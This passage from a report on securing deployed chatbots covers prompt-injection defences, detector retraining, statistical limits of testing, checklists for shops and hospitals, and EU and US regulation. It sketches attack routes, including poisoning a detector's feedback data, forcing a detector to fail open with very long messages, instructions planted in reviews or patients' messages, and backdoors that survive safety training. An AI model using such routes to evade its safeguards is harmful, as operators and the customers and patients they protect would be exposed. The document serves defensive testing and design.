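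That last figure doesn't apply to an assistant reading a stranger's email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports higher success rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. The Decoder puts the rate for a group of stronger injections at about 3.8%.

Willison (2026) thinks this kind of training makes attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage, even though 6,000 attempts to attack one assistant failed in a public challenge. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.05%. But that estimate would apply only to attackers like those who took part, and a more skilled attacker might have found something they missed.

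Anthropic also relies on detectors, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. Patil cites a 4.4% attack success rate for them and more than 3,000 hours of attempts by human testers. Those figures measure how well one version resisted attack, not how quickly Anthropic adapts its classifiers to new attacks.

### How updates can make a defence worse

Attackers can poison the feedback that a defence learns from. Suppose a prankster sends a shop hundreds of refund requests mixed with phrases from known attacks, and hurried reviewers mark them all as attacks. The software may then start blocking similar requests from honest customers. An attacker could also try to get reviewers to approve slightly suspicious messages, so that a real attack later resembles text stored as safe. Sentra-Guard stores both harmful and safe examples, so either method might work against it, but Hasan and colleagues didn't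 test this. Patil accepts that attackers could slowly corrupt the data that CivicShield's anomaly detector learns from.

Running each suspected attack on a copy of the chatbot would expose many false reports. The operator can also limit how many examples it accepts from one account and record the source of each. If it later discovers poisoning, it can delete the bad examples from a store like Sentra-Guard's. If a model has already trained on them, as in the medical experiments, the operator may have to revert to an earlier version and lose the useful updates made since.

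An update can also erase earlier protection, because training on new attacks changes the same weights that help a detector recognise old ones. Suppose a detector catches 95% of old attacks and 40% of new ones. After retraining, it catches 90% of the old and 60% of the new. If old attacks still make up nine-tenths of the total, the overall share it catches falls from

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%

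to

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%.

A team that tested only the new attacks would consider this update a success. Mixing older attacks into the new training data can reduce forgetting, and scoring each kind of attack separately will show where it remains. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's overall success rate fell with each new model, which is evidence against widespread forgetting. One kind of attack could still have become easier while the overall rate fell.

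Generated attacks are less useful for training a defence when they are too similar. The task-alignment defence by He and colleagues therefore rewards its attacking model for unfamiliar strategies. OpenAI's varied group of defenders serves a similar purpose. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several messages and has limited ability to attack through images. A model that resists nearly all of GPT-Red's attacks could therefore still fail when a customer keeps arguing over many messages.

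Google DeepMind used the same three search methods in training and testing, and its researchers accept that they can't measure protection against unknown attacks. Outside testers can fill some of these gaps. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from the UK AI Security Institute. Some led it to retrain its detectors, but others required changes to the product or to how it enforced its policies. An automated programme that could only retrain a model could not have made those other changes.

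Repeated updates may also make a detector block more harmless users. A successful attack usually gets a security team's attention, but a customer whose message the chatbot refuses may just leave. The team therefore has more reason to make the detector stricter than to relax it. If several updates raise the false positive rate from 1% to 1.5%, a service that receives 100,000 harmless messages a day will block 500 more of them. A clinic could follow up a sample of refused messages to find out whether any came from patients who needed help.

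### How many people does a slow fix expose?

A simple estimate shows what speed is worth. If attackers make a attempts a day, each succeeds with probability p against a different person, and the fix takes effect after T days, then

expected victims = a × p × T.

If an attack is attempted 200 times a day, succeeds 5% of the time and is fixed after ten days, the expected number of victims is 200 × 0.05 × 10 = 100. Fixing it after one day would reduce that number to 10. Training that had already lowered the success rate to 0.5% would also reduce it to 10, even if the fix still took ten days. Together, they would reduce it to 1.

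The ten days begin with the first attack, so they include the time before anyone notices it. Suppose a shop needs ten days to discover an attack and then three hours to retrain its detector. Adding a stored example in two minutes, instead of retraining, would spare about one of 101 victims. Sentra-Guard's fast updates would therefore matter most when staff were watching for attacks. They would have made little difference to the Instagram takeovers, which continued for 44 days before Meta discovered them.

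Reading a random sample of messages can reveal attacks that no detector has flagged. If 200 of a service's 100,000 daily messages are attacks, a reviewer who reads 50 has a chance of

1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5%

of coming across at least one. At that rate, the first discovery takes about ten and a half days on average, during which the attacks would claim about 105 victims. Reading 500 messages a day raises the chance to 63% and shortens the average wait to 1.6 days, or about 16 victims. At a minute per message, however, that takes more than eight hours a day. The estimate also assumes that the reviewer recognises every attack on sight.

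Delay does more harm if the attack is spreading. Suppose attackers make 10 attempts on the first day, double the number every day, and succeed 5% of the time. They will have made 310 attempts and harmed about 16 people after five days, rising to 10,230 attempts and about 510 people after ten.

The fix may not stop the attack completely either. If it lowers the success rate from 5% to 0.5% and attackers still make 200 attempts a day, there will be another 20 victims over the next 20 days. Attackers may also use that time to find a version that works more often, so the team has to keep measuring the success rate after releasing the fix.

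Before a fix is ready, an operator can often stop the harm by switching off the tool that attackers are using, as Meta did. Customers then have to wait or speak to a person, but the team has time to test its update properly.

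## What should an operator test before relying on a chatbot?

Before a team tests a chatbot, it should write down what it will measure and the worst figure it will accept. "Trustworthy" is too vague a standard, because two people can read the same test results and disagree about whether the chatbot meets it. If the team waits until after testing, someone may already have a reason to call the result a pass.

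### Six measurements

The shop could start by testing its refund chatbot against types of attack that its own team has never worked on, such as forged conversation records or instructions in another language. An outside tester should keep these attacks secret from the people who write the prompts and tune the filters. Once the team has fixed the faults that one type exposes, testing with it again only measures resistance to old attacks, so the next test needs a new type.

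Held-out attacks are fixed in advance, so the shop also needs testers who revise their attacks during the test. The testers' success rate means little unless the shop also records how many messages they sent, how many hours they spent and what they knew about the defences.

A success rate also gives a rude reply the same weight as a stolen address. For each successful attack, the testers should record the worst result, measured in dollars lost, customer records exposed or likely injury.

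The shop needs real customers' messages to measure false refusals. It should count every honest request that the chatbot refuses, delays or needlessly passes to staff, with a separate count for each language customers use. An overall rate of 1% could hide a rate of 10% among the few customers who write in Polish.

The shop can hold a drill to measure how quickly it detects an attack and fixes the weakness. Without telling the staff on duty, a tester plants a harmless instruction in a product review, such as one that makes the chatbot add an odd word to its replies. The tester records when somebody notices, when staff switch off the affected function and when a tested fix is in place. Meta took 44 days to notice the attacks on its support tool.

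Testers should switch off the identity check, the order database and the detector one at a time to see how the chatbot behaves without each. If the software can't confirm who owns an order, it should stop the refund. Some software lets a message through when a detector takes too long to respond, and an attacker may be able to cause that delay by sending a very long message. A clinic's chatbot should show an emergency number and pass the conversation to a nurse instead of stopping, because the patient may be asking about an overdose.

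### Testing the whole deployment, repeatedly

An operator can't get most of these figures from the vendor's tests of the model, because the results also depend on how the operator's own software works, including where it puts retrieved text. The shop therefore has to test a complete copy of its service, with the same prompt, tools, filters and staff screens but invented customers.

The operator also has to repeat the tests when something changes, even if the change looks like an improvement. In tests by Kaya and colleagues, for example, a stricter system prompt made GPT-4o more likely to misuse its notification tool when it was given forged messages.

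Most operators couldn't afford a full test after every edit. A short set of regression tests may be enough for a new greeting, but a new model, tool or source of retrieved text should be tested with new adaptive attacks. Where the vendor allows it, the operator should lock the model version so that an update doesn't arrive before the team is ready to test it.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the shop picks 300 attacks at random from a large collection, tries each one in a separate conversation, and none succeeds. The true success rate p for that collection may still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result is

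(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%.

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%. If the true rate were higher, the shop would have had less than a one-in-20 chance of a clean result. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives the approximate bound, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. One breach in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

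The calculation fails if the attacks are too similar. Suppose the 300 attacks consist of 30 rewordings of each of ten templates, and all rewordings of a template succeed or fail together. The shop has then effectively run ten trials, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

Retesting can also mislead. A chatbot with a true rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing the 300-trial test by luck. If the team makes 20 cosmetic changes and runs a fresh test after each, the chance of at least one pass is about 63%. The team should report every test it ran, including the failures.

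### When the attacker chooses the input

Even a correctly calculated bound applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same collection. Suppose the collection contains a million attacks, of which 1,000 always work and the rest never do. The true success rate is 0.1%, so the shop would be right to say that it is below 1%, and its 300-trial test would find no successful attacks 74% of the time. But an attacker who finds one of those 1,000 attacks can reuse it and succeed every time.

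Running more random trials doesn't solve this. With 3,000 trials, the shop would expect to find about three of the working attacks, leaving roughly 997 that someone else could find. The collection also leaves out attacks that nobody has written yet.

The shop can get a more relevant figure by counting campaigns instead of messages. It might give each tester 500 messages and a week to obtain an undeserved refund. If 30 testers work independently and all fail, the upper bound is

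1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

Almost one in ten such testers might therefore still succeed. This figure is much less reassuring than 1%, but it is closer to what the shop needs to know. It applies only to attackers with similar skill, access and budgets, and testers who share tips don't count as independent. Thirty weeks of skilled work also costs far more than 300 automated messages, so a small shop may do better to spend the money on stricter limits in its refund software.

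### A checklist for hospitals

Hospitals have more to check, partly because many use models that others have modified. In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose 16 checks, eight before deployment and eight after, and say who should carry out each one.

Before deployment, developers record where the training data came from and how they changed the model. The hospital's IT security staff verify those records and test for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. A clinical committee tests the model on realistic multi-step cases. The first deployment should have a narrow, clearly defined job. If a model passes the early checks but fails a late one, Goh and colleagues want the hospital to reject it and investigate, because the failure may be a sign of a sophisticated attack.

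Operators have strong reasons to check a model's origins. Goh and colleagues cite a study in which a model became more likely to produce harmful medical text when medical misinformation made up only 0.001% of its training tokens. Nobody could reliably find so little misinformation by reading samples of the training text. Goh and colleagues also cite research by Anthropic in which backdoors survived standard safety training, so a hospital can't assume that further training will remove backdoors from a downloaded model.

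After deployment, the software checks the user's identity, limits the number of requests, screens the input, and checks that each tool call is within the model's permissions. A clinician approves important actions, such as changing a medication list. The hospital records blocked requests, reviews the records regularly, and repeats its adversarial tests as new attacks appear.

The paper is a Viewpoint that argues for a proposal but reports no experiment, and Goh and colleagues say the proposal needs testing in real health systems. The checklist has no pass marks, so a committee could tick "evaluate handling of unsafe medical prompts" whatever the result. The input screening it recommends looks for known attack patterns, which reworded attacks can avoid. Goh and colleagues also expect poisoning to be easier to detect in complex clinical reasoning than in exam questions, which is plausible but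 not tested in the paper.

### Realistic mistakes and deliberate attacks

A clinic that tests its chatbot only against attackers could learn little about how it treats a confused but honest patient. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies of how medical models cope with difficult input. They judged that 11 studies used questions or tasks that a clinician might plausibly pose in routine work, three were mixed, and 19 did not meet this standard.

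In 15 of those 19 studies, the reason was deliberate deception, including the experiment in which Lee and colleagues hid instructions in patients' messages. The label "implausible" therefore means that a test doesn't resemble routine care, not that an attacker wouldn't try it. Chang and colleagues recommend using both kinds of test because they address different questions.

A clinic's realistic test could include patients who misremember a dose, notes with missing laboratory results and questions the chatbot isn't competent to answer. Some of these cases would also help the clinic prepare for attacks, because the chatbot should query a tenfold dosing error whether it comes from a tired nurse or a criminal.

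Nearly all the studies in the review tested a model's response to single prompts. A real consultation develops as new information arrives, and an attacker can build a false story gradually, so both of the clinic's tests should include long conversations. The review also excluded tools that only summarise, so its findings don't cover a scribe that just writes up consultations.

### Acceptance criteria for three chatbots

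The table gives possible criteria for a bot that only gives a shop's opening hours, an agent that issues refunds and an assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines. No standard sets these figures. They illustrate how much the requirements should change with the possible harm.

| Requirement | Opening-hours bot | Refund agent | Medication assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm from one success | A false or offensive reply | An undeserved refund of up to $100 | Serious injury or death |
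| Random attacks from unseen families | At most 3 of 300 succeed | None of 300 succeeds | None of 3,000 succeeds |
| Adaptive attacks | One tester for a day; no link to an outside site | 30 testers with 500 messages each; no refund above $100 and no access to another customer's data | The same budget, with clinicians among the testers; no unsafe advice reaches a patient |
| False refusals | Below 5%, with a link to the opening hours | Below 1%, with a reply from staff within a day | Below 1%, with a nurse available within minutes |
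| Time to detect an attack and switch off the function | One week | One day | One hour |
| If a component fails | Show the hours as ordinary text | Stop refunds and take the customer's details | Stop giving advice and connect the patient to a nurse |

The $100 limit on the refund agent should be a rule in the payment software. Programmers can then inspect and test that rule directly, which is better evidence that the limit holds than any number of failed attacks on the model. The software could also stop automatic refunds once they reach $2,000 in a day. Even if staff took three days to notice an attack, automatic refunds could then total no more than $6,000, including honest ones.

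A clinic can't cap the harm from bad advice in this way. If an attacker manipulated 1% of 10,000 conversations, 100 patients might receive dangerous instructions. To show that random attacks succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts, the clinic would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At two minutes per reply, a clinician would need 1,000 hours to judge them, and the result still wouldn't apply to an attacker who chose the input.

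A narrower function is better when one successful attack could do permanent harm and ordinary software can't block it. The medication assistant could send reminders at the times a doctor has set, or collect the patient's question for a pharmacist. Both are less useful than immediate advice, but the clinic could test them properly.

When a question needs individual judgement, the patient should speak to a person. Support staff make mistakes too, and attackers have long known how to deceive them, so the clinic should run the same drills on its telephone line. The line also needs enough staff, because a patient who can't get through may come to more harm than one who gets an imperfect answer from a chatbot.

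A shop that only needs a bot to give its opening hours probably doesn't need a chatbot. A web page that lists the hours is simpler and can't follow a planted instruction.

### Binding law in the European Union

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, they must also include measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

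Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or prescribe a particular test. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) find legal challenges and shortcomings in its provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Technical standards should eventually supply more detail, but they are late.

That delay is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. The National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among the stand-alone uses, and medical devices among the products. The opening-hours bot and the refund agent probably fall outside both groups. A medication assistant that counts as a medical device could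 come under the 2028 date.

Even then, the Commission may limit some of the duties, including those in Article 15, where a product's own safety law gives equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. Systems on the market before the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption for older systems could discourage developers from redesigning them to make them safer.

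### Binding and proposed rules in the United States

The Security Rule of HIPAA, the main US federal law on health privacy, already applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and contractors that handle electronic patient data for them. According to the official text at eCFR, these organisations must analyse their risks, have procedures to prevent, detect, contain and correct security violations, and update their protections as needed.

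The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) also requires periodic evaluations, including after operational changes that affect the security of patient data. Giving a chatbot access to medical records seems to be such a change, and replacing its model might be another. Organisations must also have a plan for continuing critical work securely in an emergency.

The US health department (HHS) proposed much more specific rules in *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). According to Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027*, the rules would require penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, at least once a year and scans for known weaknesses at least every six months. Organisations would also have to include AI software that handles patient data in an inventory of their technology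 (Healthcare Law Insights, 2025). The law firm McGuireWoods notes that the department asked for comments on AI but did not propose new rules for it.

None of this is binding yet. The department now forecasts the final rule for July 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI*, after missing an earlier target of May 2026. Even with a yearly penetration test, a chatbot could go untested through many changes of model and prompt.

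The department did finish a separate rule on patient privacy in November 2026. The National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* explains that the rule leaves the Security Rule unchanged but restricts identity checks that get in the way of patients who want their records. Most of its requirements apply from 19 July 2027. A clinic that uses a chatbot to handle records requests will have to test whether it keeps impostors out and lets real patients through.

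### Voluntary guidance

NIST and OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publish guidance for operators. NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), part of a framework for managing AI risks, covers prompt injection and recommends adversarial testing. The guidance is voluntary, so an operator that ignores it doesn't break the law for that reason alone.

Goh and colleagues draw many of the threats they describe from OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, including prompt injection, leaked system prompts, excessive permissions and uncontrolled use of computing power. A team can use the list to find risks it has overlooked, but the list has no pass mark. An operator can therefore learn little about how often attacks succeed from a supplier's claim to have "addressed the OWASP Top 10".

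An operator can still make voluntary guidance binding by writing it into a contract. A clinic buying a medication assistant could require the supplier to provide the results of adaptive tests, state the attackers' budget and repeat the tests before each new model goes live.
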